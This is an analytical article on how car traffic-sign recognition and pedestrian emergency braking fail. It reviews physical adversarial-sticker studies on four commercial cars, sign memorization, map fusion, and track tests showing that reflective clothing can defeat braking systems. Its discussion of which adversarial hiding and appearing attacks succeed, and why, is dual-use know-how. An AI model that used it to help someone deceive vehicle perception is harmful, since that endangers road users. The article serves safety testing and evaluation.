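Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested adversarial patterns this way on four commercial cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They name five candidate models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but don't reveal which four they used. Of the cars, which they label C1 to C4, C1 recognizes stop signs, C3 and C4 recognize speed limit signs, and C2 recognizes both, which makes five pairs of car and sign type.

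Wang and colleagues tested three published hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE. The RP2 they used is the object-detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' sticker method. Wang's team computed each attack on two source networks, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, so each pair of car and sign faced six patterns, making 30 combinations in all. None of the original teams had published their code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks. In the original papers' set-ups, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE did about as well as the originals, and the rebuilt SIB did better.

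The researchers ran the tests on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. Each run started about 50 metres from the sign, too far away for the car to detect a clean one, and the driver approached at 5 mph (8 km/h). They ran each combination three times. An attack on the stop sign succeeded if the car failed to display the sign before passing it, and an attack on the 25 mph sign succeeded if the limit was missing from the display as the car passed. C2, C3 and C4 show a new limit only when the car is halfway past the sign, so their displays don't indicate when they detected it.

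All the cars displayed the clean signs in every run. The table compares the attacks' success on the cars with the transfer rates in the original papers.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Successful combinations, YOLOv5 patterns | Successful combinations, Faster R-CNN patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

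Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) succeeded, compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both succeeded against C2's stop-sign recognition in all three runs. None of the patterns affected C2's speed-limit recognition. FTE failed on every car, although its inventors had reported success on an unnamed commercial vehicle.

The 6.67% average poorly describes the risk to any particular car, because two of the patterns hid the stop sign from C2 every time and no pattern worked on the other three cars. The comparison with 51.6% is also rough, because the original rates are per frame on research networks and the new one is per approach by a complete car.

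Wang and colleagues used clean signs as their only control, but four other patterns on the same sign had no effect on C2, which suggests that the particular design mattered.

UC Irvine, where the team worked, announced in a 2025 press release that stickers can confuse "self-driving vehicles". The team measured sign displays in cars with a human driver and didn't test whether any car would drive through a junction.

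### Spatial memorization

While investigating why so many attacks failed, the researchers found that some of the cars keep signs in memory. They parked each car, displayed a sign by the roadside ahead for one or three seconds, hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been.

C2, C3 and C4 retained the sign in every trial, including those with a one-second view and a 60-second wait. The speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the empty spot, and C2's stop sign stayed on until the car had passed. C1 didn't retain the stop sign in any trial. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps an object for less than three seconds after it goes out of view, which is too short to explain the 60-second results. The three cars must have stored the sign along with its position, a design called spatial memorization. The longest wait tested was 60 seconds, so the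 real limit may be much longer.

Memory makes hiding attacks harder, because a single detection is enough for the car to display the sign. But memory alone doesn't explain the 28 failures well. C1 has no such memory, yet none of the six patterns fooled it, and C2, which does have it, is the only one of the four cars that any pattern fooled. The cars' detectors probably differ in other ways that matter at least as much, such as their training images or thresholds.

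### Every opportunity or just one

Suppose a car has N opportunities to detect and memorize a sign during an approach. An attack succeeds at each opportunity with probability p, and the outcomes are independent. A hiding attack has to succeed every time, so its chance of success is

p^N.

An appearing attack has to succeed only once. It fails at all N opportunities with probability (1 − p)^N, so its chance of success is

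1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Opportunities (N) | Hiding, p = 0.5 | Appearing, p = 0.5 | Hiding, p = 0.9 | Appearing, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% | 59% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 35% | 65% |

With ten opportunities, an attack that works half the time will almost never hide a sign but will almost certainly create a false one. A pattern that hides the sign 90% of the time still fails in about two out of three approaches, and a counterfeit that works only 10% of the time succeeds in about the same share. A car without memory would need a different calculation, based on what its tracker retains when the driver has to react.

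### When frames are correlated

Successive frames are not independent, because they show the same sign, in nearly the same light, to the same network. If the frames were perfectly correlated, the attack would either work throughout an approach or not at all, and both formulas would give p for any N.

Real approaches lie in between. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pattern works at 90% of opportunities on cloudy days and 10% on sunny days, and that half of all days are cloudy, so the average is still 50%. With ten opportunities, hiding succeeds in 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 17% of approaches, compared with 0.1% if the opportunities were independent. Appearing succeeds in about 83% instead of 99.9%. Correlation therefore makes hiding easier and appearing harder than the simple formula implies.

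*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) measured how much correlation can matter for ordinary degradation. The researchers took series of ten images from approaches to German signs and added realistic combinations of rain, darkness, haze, dirt and other problems, most of which stayed the same throughout a series. The network misclassified 7.89% of the single images. A majority vote over all ten images in a series was wrong 3.69% of the time.

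If the errors had been independent, a vote over ten images would have been wrong in fewer than one series in 1,000. The real improvement was much smaller, even though the sign also grew larger in the images as the car approached. Dirt that makes a 30 look like an 80 in one frame will probably do so in the next. Groß and colleagues also tried multiplying the frames' error probabilities, as if they were independent, and found the resulting estimates highly overconfident.

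C2's results also suggest that the opportunities were not independent. At 5 mph, the last 30 metres take about 13 seconds. If the car gets one opportunity a second, a pattern has to succeed 39 times in a row to hide the sign in all three runs. If the opportunities were independent, the pattern would need a success rate of about 98% at each one to have an even chance of hiding the sign throughout. Either the two patterns fooled C2's detector almost perfectly, or a success at one moment made success at the next more likely.

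### The study's own formulas

An attack's success usually changes with distance, so a single value of p is too crude. Wang and colleagues divide the approach into n equal segments and measure the share of frames in which the attack succeeds in each, f₁ to fₙ. For hiding and appearing attacks, they then estimate vehicle-level success as

SysHA = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(d/(nvt))

SysAA = 1 − [(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)]^(d/(nvt)).

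Here d is the distance from which the network can detect a clean sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the shortest time in which the car can memorize a sign. The car travels vt metres per opportunity, so it gets d/(vt) opportunities in total and d/(nvt) in each segment. If all the segments have the same success rate, the formulas reduce to the two simpler ones above.

The researchers applied SysHA to printed stop signs that they had filmed outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The first three rows of the table show results for attacks tested on the same network used to compute them. The last row shows the average for all three attacks on six other networks.

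| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated vehicle-level success (SysHA) |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| All three, transferred | 39.1% | 12.6% |

RP2 hid the sign in 99.9% or more of frames beyond 20 metres but in only 10% between 5 and 10 metres. That weak segment accounts for much of the reduction in its score, because the formula multiplies the segment results together.

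The formulas can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On the networks used to compute the attacks, the hiding version of SIB succeeded about three times as often per frame as the appearing version. But its estimated vehicle-level success rate was 45.1%, compared with 87.6% for the appearing version.

These estimates depend heavily on t, the time needed to memorize a sign, and the memory experiment established only that one second is long enough. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds from 25 to 35 mph. For RP2 at 30 mph, the formula gives about 15% if t is one second and about 2% if it is half a second. A carmaker knows the true value for its own system and should use it. The formulas also treat opportunities as independent, so they probably understate hiding and overstate appearing.

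### Detections that come too late

SysHA counts an attack as a failure if the car detects the sign at any point before passing it. This makes sense for a dashboard display, and for a speed limit that applies only from the sign onwards, but it is too lenient if the car has to stop by itself.

In the stop-sign tests of Vassilev and colleagues, a car travelling at 30 mph needed about 25.5 metres to stop on a dry road. RP2 and SIB both hid the sign in every frame between 25 and 30 metres. A car that first detected the sign at 8 metres would show it on the display but still drive into the junction. For an automated driving system, the tester should count only the opportunities to detect the sign before the car has to brake. The car has fewer of these, and the sign is small in the image, so hiding attacks could be much more effective than SysHA suggests.

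The same limit can make appearing attacks less effective. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* tested counterfeit stop signs on a complete driving system in a simulator, with ten runs for each design. The car stopped every time for the researchers' own DiffSign image, which it detected from far away, but never for three older designs, which it detected only at short range. One detection may be enough to put a false sign in a car's memory, but it has to come early enough to affect the driving.

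The same researchers drove two commercial cars past DiffSign posters on real roads on a sunny afternoon, ten times for each arrangement. A false 5 km/h limit or a false children-crossing sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs. This is consistent with the prediction that appearing attacks are easy, but it isn't strong evidence for the role of memory. A research detector had already reported the false 5 km/h limit in nearly every frame, so memory was hardly needed for the attack to succeed.

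### Limits of the four-car study

The low speed probably made the cars look safer from hiding attacks than they would be in traffic. If memorizing a sign takes one second, a car has about 13 chances to do so over 30 metres at 5 mph but only two at 30 mph. SysHA for the RP2 pattern is then about 15% at 30 mph and practically zero at 5 mph. Motion blur at higher speeds could weaken both the pattern and the car's ability to read the sign, so only a faster test can show whether the attack would succeed more often in traffic.

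All the runs took place in bright daylight, at 25,000 to 30,000 lux. Each combination had only three runs, and three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate well below 100%. Testing 14 signs three times each took more than two hours per car, and Wang and colleagues point out that the light would change completely during 30 runs of each. A tester with less time for each car could use fewer patterns and repeat them more often.

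They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of cars with traffic sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. To get this figure, they added up all sales of the five candidate brands, including the one they didn't test, and assumed that every model from a brand behaves alike. The study is better treated as evidence about four cars with the software they had at the time. Newer cars, or the same cars after an update, could do better or worse.

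### Faded signs and persistent mistakes

Memory helps against ordinary degradation in the same way as against a hiding attack. If a car misses a worn sign with probability q at each of N opportunities, and the misses are independent, it misses the sign altogether with probability q^N. A parked lorry may hide the sign for most of the approach but leave it in full view for one second, which is enough for a car like C2. Memory also helps when a sign is readable at 30 metres but covered by leaves at 10.

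Memory helps less with fading, which can keep a sign's score below the threshold for the whole approach. Testers should therefore expect memory to help more with passing obstructions and brief glare than with fading or dirt, and should report these conditions separately.

Roads often repeat a sign, so a car that misses the first one may read the next. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) tested a sign reader on about 35 minutes of driving through construction zones. It recognized only 54% of 39 speed-limit signs, mainly because of rain at night and heavy fog, but in nine of ten clips it recognized the first or second sign it passed. If misses were independent, it would miss both signs in about two of ten clips, so this result is consistent with chance. After a miss, the car still uses the wrong limit until it reaches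 a sign it can read.

Memory can also preserve mistakes. If a car has a 1% chance of falsely detecting a sign at each opportunity in front of a certain advertisement, ten independent opportunities give it about a 10% chance of storing a false sign. The car may then display a false speed limit long after it has passed the advertisement.

Misclassification is more complicated, since the result depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. Suppose a car reads a dirty 30 sign as 80 from far away and correctly from nearby. It will display 80 if it keeps the first reading and 30 if it keeps the latest. Wang and colleagues did not test this, but their parked-car method would be suitable. The tester would show one limit for a few seconds, replace it with another, hide both and drive past.

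Any such test also needs to clear the car's memory between runs. A car that detected the clean sign may still display it after the tester covers the sign with a pattern, and the attack will appear to fail. The DiffSign researchers drove each car away from the site after every run and made sure its memory was clear before the next.

### Counting distance or counting signs

Even a test of the whole vehicle can hide failures if it averages over the wrong unit. In the European Union, new cars must have intelligent speed assistance, which displays the speed limit and either warns a driver who exceeds it or limits the car's speed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires the displayed limit to be correct for at least 90% of the distance in a road test, and for at least 80% on each of three types of road. The requirement applies only to uncovered signs without significant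 fading or damage, in weather that doesn't affect their visibility, so a car can pass without being tested on degraded or obscured signs.

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organization, drove three cars for about 4,500 miles and checked the display each time the speed limit changed. The table shows the results reported in Auto Express's *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*.

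| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

The MG passes the distance requirement while getting about one change in four wrong, which can easily happen if the errors are short. On a 100 km route with 20 changes of limit, a car that shows the wrong limit for 500 metres after five of them is right for 97.5% of the distance but only 75% of the changes. The percentage of changes is more useful for measuring sign recognition, because for most of the distance the car only has to keep displaying a limit it already has.

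All three cars also displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, such as 5 and 100 mph. Thatcham warns that such errors can cause harsh braking or acceleration if the limit sets the cruise control's speed (Awan, 2026, *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*). Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating body, introduced its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2025) in January 2026. The protocol scores both distance and changes of limit, and its road test covers at least 2,000 km in three to five countries, with at least 10% of the distance at night.

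### How maps help and mislead

A map can supply a speed limit when the sign is faded, covered in snow or missing, and it can help the car reject implausible signs. Neither effect could have influenced the four-car study, because no map would include temporary signs on the roof of a parking structure. Wang and colleagues also found no evidence that the brands they tested combined camera and map data for this function. A car with a good map might display a stop sign that a pattern has hidden from its camera.

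But a map can be out of date. EU rules require carmakers that rely on maps to offer updates at least once a year, so a car that follows the rules can still show an old speed limit months after it changed. Kia's owner's manual page *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* lists navigation errors, new roads, roadworks and an unstable connection to the map server among the possible causes of problems. Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance told Auto Express that the Tesla struggled in the countryside, where its map data was poorer.

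Combining speed limits from a map with camera readings doesn't guarantee a good result. The MG ZS Hybrid does this, according to Euro NCAP. An MG ZS came last in Thatcham's test, though it may have been a different version of the car.

Maps make sign-recognition failures harder to notice. If a car misses a dirty 40 sign at roadworks and its map gives the usual limit of 60, the driver sees a plausible number and has no reason to suspect an error. Even a correct display doesn't prove that the camera read the sign, because the limit may have come from the map. A tester can separate the two sources by choosing places where the sign and the map give different limits.

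| Sign on the road | Limit in the map | What the display can show |
|---|---|---|
| Readable 30 | None, as on private land | Whether the camera can read the sign |
| Covered 30 | 30 | Whether the map can replace a sign the camera can't read |
| Readable 30 | 50, out of date | Which source the car prefers when they disagree |
| Covered 30 | 50, out of date | Whether the car displays the old limit without any warning |

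The last two tests are possible wherever a road authority has recently changed a limit. The tester should approach from beyond the detection distance. For the tests with a covered sign, the tester should also make sure that the car has not passed the uncovered sign earlier that day.

Some maps are made from the detections of many cars, so one car's error can spread to others. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026) notes that poles, billboards and parts of buildings can cause false detections of signs, and includes such errors in its simulation. Combining reports from many cars should remove a mistake that only one of them makes, but not one shared by every car with the same detector, such as reading a billboard as a speed limit. If a false limit keeps appearing at the same place, the tester can cover the billboard and drive past again after clearing the car's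 memory. If the limit still appears, it has probably entered the map.

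## Testing pedestrian detection with ordinary and high-visibility clothing

Clothing that helps drivers notice a person at night can make some cars less likely to brake for them. Three organizations have found this in track tests published since January 2025. They tested complete cars with pedestrian automatic emergency braking (pedestrian AEB), so they could measure when a car braked but not its detector's output.

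### What clothing does to the image

A detector needs some difference in brightness or colour between a person and the background. A common measure of brightness contrast is

C = (Lp − Lb)/Lb,

where Lp is the brightness of the clothing and Lb that of the background. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the road behind a pedestrian has a brightness of 0.5. A black coat with a brightness of 0.25 has a contrast of −0.5 and appears as a silhouette. A white coat with a brightness of 5 has a contrast of +9. If a new street lamp doubles the light on the pedestrian but not on the road behind, the black coat reaches 0.5 and its contrast falls to zero. More light can therefore make a person harder to see. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, cite US guidance that puts lamps at least 3 metres before a crossing, so that pedestrians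 appear brighter than their background.

Contrast can also vary across one body. A white shirt above black trousers may look like a torso with no legs, and the edges in a boldly checked coat's pattern may be stronger than the person's outline. In the shuffled-picture experiment described earlier, breaking up local shape harmed an older network much more than removing texture did, so a broken outline is a plausible cause of missed detections.

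Retroreflective material can send hundreds of times more headlamp light back to the camera than ordinary cloth does. As with glare on a sign, the material appears in the image as a flat white patch without folds or shading, and some of the light spreads to neighbouring pixels. If the camera shortens its exposure to compensate, the rest of the person appears darker.

When someone wears retroreflective strips on dark clothes, the camera may record only the strips. Strips on the wrists and ankles swing separately as the person walks. Human drivers are good at recognizing this pattern, known as biological motion, which is why safety clothing often has strips at the joints. A detector that processes one frame at a time cannot use the movement and receives only scattered bright bars.

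These effects on the image are well established, as is the benefit of the strips for human drivers. It is still conjecture which of these effects causes a particular car to miss a person.

### The IIHS tests of four outfits

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tested a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. Each car drove towards a crossing at 40 km/h (25 mph) while an adult dummy crossed from the near or far side. Without braking, the car would have hit the dummy 25% of the way across the car's width.

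The dummy wore black clothes, black clothes with a retroreflective running jacket, black clothes with 3-centimetre retroreflective strips on the limbs and major joints, or white clothes. The crossing had either no street lighting or street lighting of 10 or 20 lux. US guidance recommends 20 lux. The researchers tested every combination of clothing and lighting with low beams, and also tested black clothes with high beams and no street lighting.

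The table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), shows how much each car slowed on average before reaching the dummy. An average below 100% means at least one run ended in a collision.

| Car | Clothing (low beams unless stated) | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | Black | 0% | 9% | 39% |
| Honda CR-V | Black, high beams | 40% | Not tested | Not tested |
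| Honda CR-V | White | 0% | 95% | 62% |
| Honda CR-V | Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Mazda CX-5 | Black, high beams | 68% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mazda CX-5 | White | 38% | 33% | 32% |
| Mazda CX-5 | Reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | Black, white or reflective jacket | 100% | 100% | 100% |
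| Subaru Forester | Black, high beams | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Subaru Forester | Reflective strips | 100% | 82% | 100% |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of 55 runs, the Mazda in 88% of 59 and the Subaru in one of 53. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for the strips. The researchers stopped testing a combination after two clear failures or two clear successes in a row, and otherwise did up to three runs. The strip results for the Honda and Mazda therefore probably come from about a dozen runs each, counting both directions and all three lighting levels.

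The Mazda's results are the better evidence that the strips did harm. It slowed by 30% for plain black clothes on an unlit road and by 84% at 20 lux, but didn't slow in either condition when the strips were added. On the unlit road with low beams, the Honda didn't slow for any outfit, so those runs can't show any effect of clothing. Only its runs under street lighting are useful for comparing clothes. In those, it slowed by 9% and 39% for black clothes and not at all for the strips or the jacket.

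The jacket's effect on the Mazda depended on the lighting. Compared with black clothes, it increased the speed reduction by 23 percentage points without street lighting and by 27 points at 10 lux, but decreased it by 22 points at 20 lux. The average, a benefit of about 9 points, doesn't match the car's behaviour at any of these lighting levels.

White clothes had no consistent effect either. Under street lighting, the Honda slowed much more for white than for black. At 20 lux, the Mazda slowed far less for white than for black, although white should have stood out better against a dark road, so brightness contrast alone can't explain the results. The Honda also did worse with white clothes at 20 lux than at 10, but with so few runs that difference could be due to chance.

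Each percentage combines crossings from both sides, which could hide a difference between the two directions. A 50% average could mean that the car halved its speed every time, or that it stopped for a person coming from the right and did not slow down for one coming from the left. A tester should report the two directions separately, along with the impact speed in each run.

The Subaru probably slowed less before its single collision than the press release indicates. IIHS states that the car slowed by more than 80% in that run. Combined with 52 complete stops, that would give an average speed reduction of more than 99%, but Kidd and Spivey report 98%. The 82% in the table is more likely the average for all the runs in that combination, which would mean the car barely slowed before the collision.

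### Possible causes and the companies' responses

IIHS did not establish why the two cars did not respond to the strips. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have treated the strips as a "segmented form" instead of a complete person. They also suggest that the hardware may be insufficient or the detection software too brittle. These are hypotheses because the researchers recorded the cars' movements and dashboards but not the detectors' outputs.

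Radar did not prevent the failure. Two of the three cars had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that failed with the strips had it. Strips on a coat shouldn't make a body much harder for radar to detect. The car's software may have required the camera to identify a person before braking, but the tests can't confirm this explanation.

The CR-V had earned "advanced", the second-best result, in IIHS's regular night-time rating, which uses a dummy in a black shirt and blue trousers. The rating evidently didn't predict how the car would respond to other clothes. Kidd and Spivey warn that standardized dummies may encourage carmakers to design their systems too narrowly, and advise testing organizations to vary the clothing.

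Mazda and Honda both responded to Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can’t See People*. Mazda was already using the results in its work on crash avoidance, especially for pedestrians at night. Honda promised to analyse the results and called the testing "non-standard". Neither company offered a technical explanation.

### The AAA tests of road workers' clothing

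Road workers don't usually wear reflective strips on black cloth, so the American motoring club AAA tested clothing that meets ANSI Class 3, a US standard for high-visibility workwear. The dummy wore a fluorescent shirt and trousers with retroreflective material.

AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) covers four cars: the 2024 Honda Accord and the 2025 Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3. Each car drove at 40 km/h towards a dummy crossing at 5 km/h, timed so that the middle of the front bumper would hit the dummy if the car did not brake. The night runs used low beams, with no street lighting. The table shows how many of five runs ended without a collision.

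| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, Class 3 | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

At night, the cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs with ordinary clothes and 13 of 20 with Class 3 clothing. Although these totals are similar, the Accord neither warned nor braked in any of its five night runs with Class 3 clothing, and it hit the dummy at full speed each time.

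On its own, that result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Accord responded in only three of five night runs with ordinary clothes. If clothing had no effect, there would still be about a 1 in 12 chance that all three responses fell in the ordinary-clothing runs. The IIHS results strengthen the case, because another Honda did not respond to either kind of reflective clothing, even under street lighting bright enough for it to respond to plain black clothing.

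The Accord also stopped for Class 3 clothing in every daytime run. The clothes had the same cut and colour by day, so these alone can't have caused the failure at night. Something about the clothing at night must have contributed, and retroreflection is the obvious candidate.

For the Malibu, the improvement from one success to three could easily be due to chance. If clothing had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear about half the time. The warning distances are more informative. When the dummy wore Class 3 clothing, the Malibu gave its warning 11 to 18 metres away. When the dummy wore ordinary clothes, the car gave its warning at 9 to 15 metres in four runs and gave none in the fifth. Pairing each Class 3 run with each ordinary-clothing run gives 25 pairs, and the warning came earlier with Class 3 clothing in 23 of them, so the clothing probably helped this car detect the dummy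 sooner.

The Malibu didn't brake any sooner, though. It began braking about 6 to 9 metres from the dummy with either outfit. The extra successes may have come partly from the test driver, who had to release the accelerator within half a second of the warning. An earlier warning meant the car started slowing earlier.

The Tesla's daytime results depended even more on the driver. With ordinary clothes, the Tesla warned in all five runs but never applied automatic braking. It slowed only because the driver released the accelerator, which started regenerative braking, where the car slows by charging its battery. At the measured 0.2 g, a car needs more than 31 metres to stop from 40 km/h, and the warnings came 24 to 27 metres from the dummy. In the three runs without a collision, the car was therefore still moving when the dummy cleared its path, with 14 to 22 centimetres to spare. The other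 two runs ended in collisions at about 26 km/h, although AAA's report describes regenerative braking as sufficient to avoid impact. Regenerative braking would not have started if a distracted driver had kept a foot on the accelerator.

AAA tested earlier versions of the same four models at night in 2019, and none of them responded to the dummy in any of 16 runs. Pedestrian AEB has clearly improved in the dark since then, but not for every outfit.

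### A third test and the placement of the strips

In October 2026 the German motoring club ADAC published night-time tests of six cars: a Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. ADAC first found the highest speed at which each car could avoid a dummy without reflective clothing, then used that speed as the reference for the reflective outfits.

In the tests reported in Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht*, all six cars avoided an adult dummy in a shop-bought safety vest. When the dummy wore the standard workwear of builders, police and rescue crews, nearly every car detected it far too late or not at all. The Mercedes warned late or braked only partially. All six cars detected a child dummy in dark clothes, but only the Mercedes detected one with reflective clothing and a school bag that ran out from behind a parked car.

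Testing each car near its limit makes the method sensitive, because even a slight delay in detection can cause a collision. It could also exaggerate the effect of clothing if a car passed at its reference speed by luck and would often fail at that speed even without a change of clothing. The results with the vest make this less likely, since all six cars avoided the dummy wearing it.

ADAC's experts suspect that reflective strips close to the ground confuse the systems, a spokesman said in dpa-AFX's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*. This fits the difference between the vest, which covers only the torso, and workwear, which often has strips on the trousers. It also fits the Mazda's response to the jacket and the strips in the IIHS tests, but not the CR-V's, which did not respond to a reflective jacket worn with plain black trousers. Workwear also has more reflective material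 than a vest, and a school bag changes a child's outline, so the ADAC tests don't isolate the effect of the strips' height.

ADAC also suspects the software that classifies road users more than the sensors. Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí* reports that some of the tested cars use only cameras and others add radar, so one type of sensor can't easily explain the failures. If ADAC is right, software updates could fix many of the cars already on the road.

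Reflective clothing is still worth wearing. ADAC judges that the benefit of being visible to drivers is much larger than the added risk from a braking system that reacts late, and Kidd told Streetsblog USA that governments should keep recommending the clothing.

### Why the studies can differ

| | IIHS | AAA | ADAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Three, model year 2023 | Four, model years 2024 and 2025 | Six current models |
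| Reflective clothing | Jacket or limb strips, with black clothes | Fluorescent shirt and trousers with retroreflective material | Vest, standard workwear, and a child's clothing with school bag |
| Light | Night, with 0, 10 or 20 lux | Day, and night without street lighting | Night |
| Speed | 40 km/h | 40 km/h | Different for each car |

The choice of cars probably explains much of the difference. No model appears in more than one study, and in each study one car handled clothing that another did not. The results for Honda agree fairly well. The two American studies seem to conflict mainly because AAA's other three cars handled reflective clothing well, while IIHS's Mazda did not handle the strips.

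The cloth between the strips may also affect detection. Black cloth can be invisible at night, leaving only the strips visible, while fluorescent cloth reflects more light and helps preserve the shape of the body. Kidd and Spivey raised the possibility that strips on fluorescent cloth would not impair detection, but the Accord's five failures and the ADAC workwear results suggest that they do for some cars.

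The geometry was easier in the AAA tests. A dummy coming from the near side at 5 km/h takes about a third of a second longer to reach the middle of a car 1.8 metres wide than to reach the 25% point. The car covers 3.6 metres in that time, which is enough for a car that responds late to narrowly miss the dummy. The AAA driver also released the accelerator after a warning.

Finally, the order of the runs could have affected the AAA results. Night testing began about an hour after sunset, and each car completed its runs with the dummy in ordinary clothes before its runs with the dummy in Class 3 clothing. If the sky was still getting darker, the runs with reflective clothing took place in slightly worse conditions. This can't explain why the Malibu and Tesla did better in those runs, but it might have contributed to the Accord's failures.

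### A track test that isolates clothing

A useful test changes the clothing while keeping the dummy, its path, the car and the light the same. Putting an orange suit with silver strips on a dummy dressed in black changes its colour, brightness, outline and reflectivity at once. If the car then fails to brake, the tester knows that the suit is a problem but not which part of it. Comparing outfits that differ in fewer of these properties can help identify the cause.

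| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Workwear with its strips exposed, and with matt grey tape over them | Retroreflection, with the garment and layout unchanged |
| The same strips on black cloth and on orange cloth | The visibility of the body between the strips |
| Equal areas of reflective material as limb strips and as one chest panel | The arrangement of the material, including its height |
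| The same strips on the upper arms and on the lower legs | Height above the ground, though leg strips also move differently |
| Strips on moving legs and on stiff legs | The separate movement of the strips |
| A checked coat and a plain coat of the same average brightness | An everyday pattern |
| Plain black, grey and white clothes of the same cut | Brightness contrast |

Taping over the strips is probably the most useful of these controls. It keeps the reflective film in place, so any effect the film has on radar should stay about the same. If the car brakes for the taped suit but not the untaped one, retroreflection is the cause. If it brakes for neither, the tester should look at the colour or cut of the suit.

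Everyday patterns are worth testing because the IIHS outfits were all plain apart from the strips, and AAA and ADAC concentrated on safety clothing. Stripes, checks and camouflage are common on the street. Patterns computed to defeat detectors are a separate problem with separate controls.

The effect of clothing can reverse between lighting levels, as it did with the Mazda, so the tester should compare outfits under the same lighting and headlight beam, then repeat the comparison with different lighting and beams to see whether the difference between outfits changes. High beams generally help. An earlier IIHS analysis of 5,894 trials, *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, found that cars responded later at night with low beams than with high beams or by day. But high beams also send more light to the strips, so they might make overexposure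 worse even if they help with black clothes. IIHS tried high beams only with black clothes, which leaves this question open.

The backgrounds should include at least one plain dark scene and one with reflective posts, cones or barriers. A detector may have learned to associate bright bars at night with roadside equipment, which would be especially dangerous in roadworks. This too is conjecture, and placing the same dummy in front of both backgrounds would test it. The tests should also include a person standing still, as road workers often do, and crossings from both sides.

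Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Seven outfits, three lighting levels, two headlight beams, two kinds of movement and two backgrounds make 168 combinations, or 840 runs if each is repeated five times. A better plan is to start by testing every outfit at every lighting level with low beams, one kind of movement and one background, which takes 21 combinations. The tester can then vary the beam, movement and background for the outfits that caused detection problems and for their matched controls.

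Testers also need to adjust the difficulty of the test for each car. They can't compare outfits using a car that doesn't respond to any of them, like the CR-V on the unlit road, or one that always stops. To find clothing that makes detection worse, they should start at a speed where the car reliably stops for plain dark clothes. They need a speed high enough that the car sometimes fails to stop if they want to find clothing that helps. Because the difficulty differs between cars, testers should use the results only to compare outfits on the same car, not to rank cars.

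The tester should use the outfits in random order so that changes in the sky, tyres or brakes don't all affect one outfit. For every run, the tester should record the distances at which the warning and braking began, the speed at impact and whether the driver released the accelerator. Counting only collisions loses much of this information, as the Malibu's warnings show. With access to the logs, the tester can also find out which stage of the system failed.

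### A stop sign on a T-shirt

Clothing can also cause a false detection. Videos posted online in 2024 show driverless Waymo cars stopping near a man standing by the road in a T-shirt printed with a stop sign. The cars seem to have detected the printed sign as a real one. If so, the shirt is an appearing attack that needs no computed pattern.

The videos can't establish whether a car stopped for the man or for the printed sign, because the two are always in the same place. A car driving cautiously might stop for a person standing close to the road who looks ready to cross, even without the sign. Both could also contribute, for instance if a weak sign detection made the car drive more cautiously around a pedestrian it would otherwise have passed.

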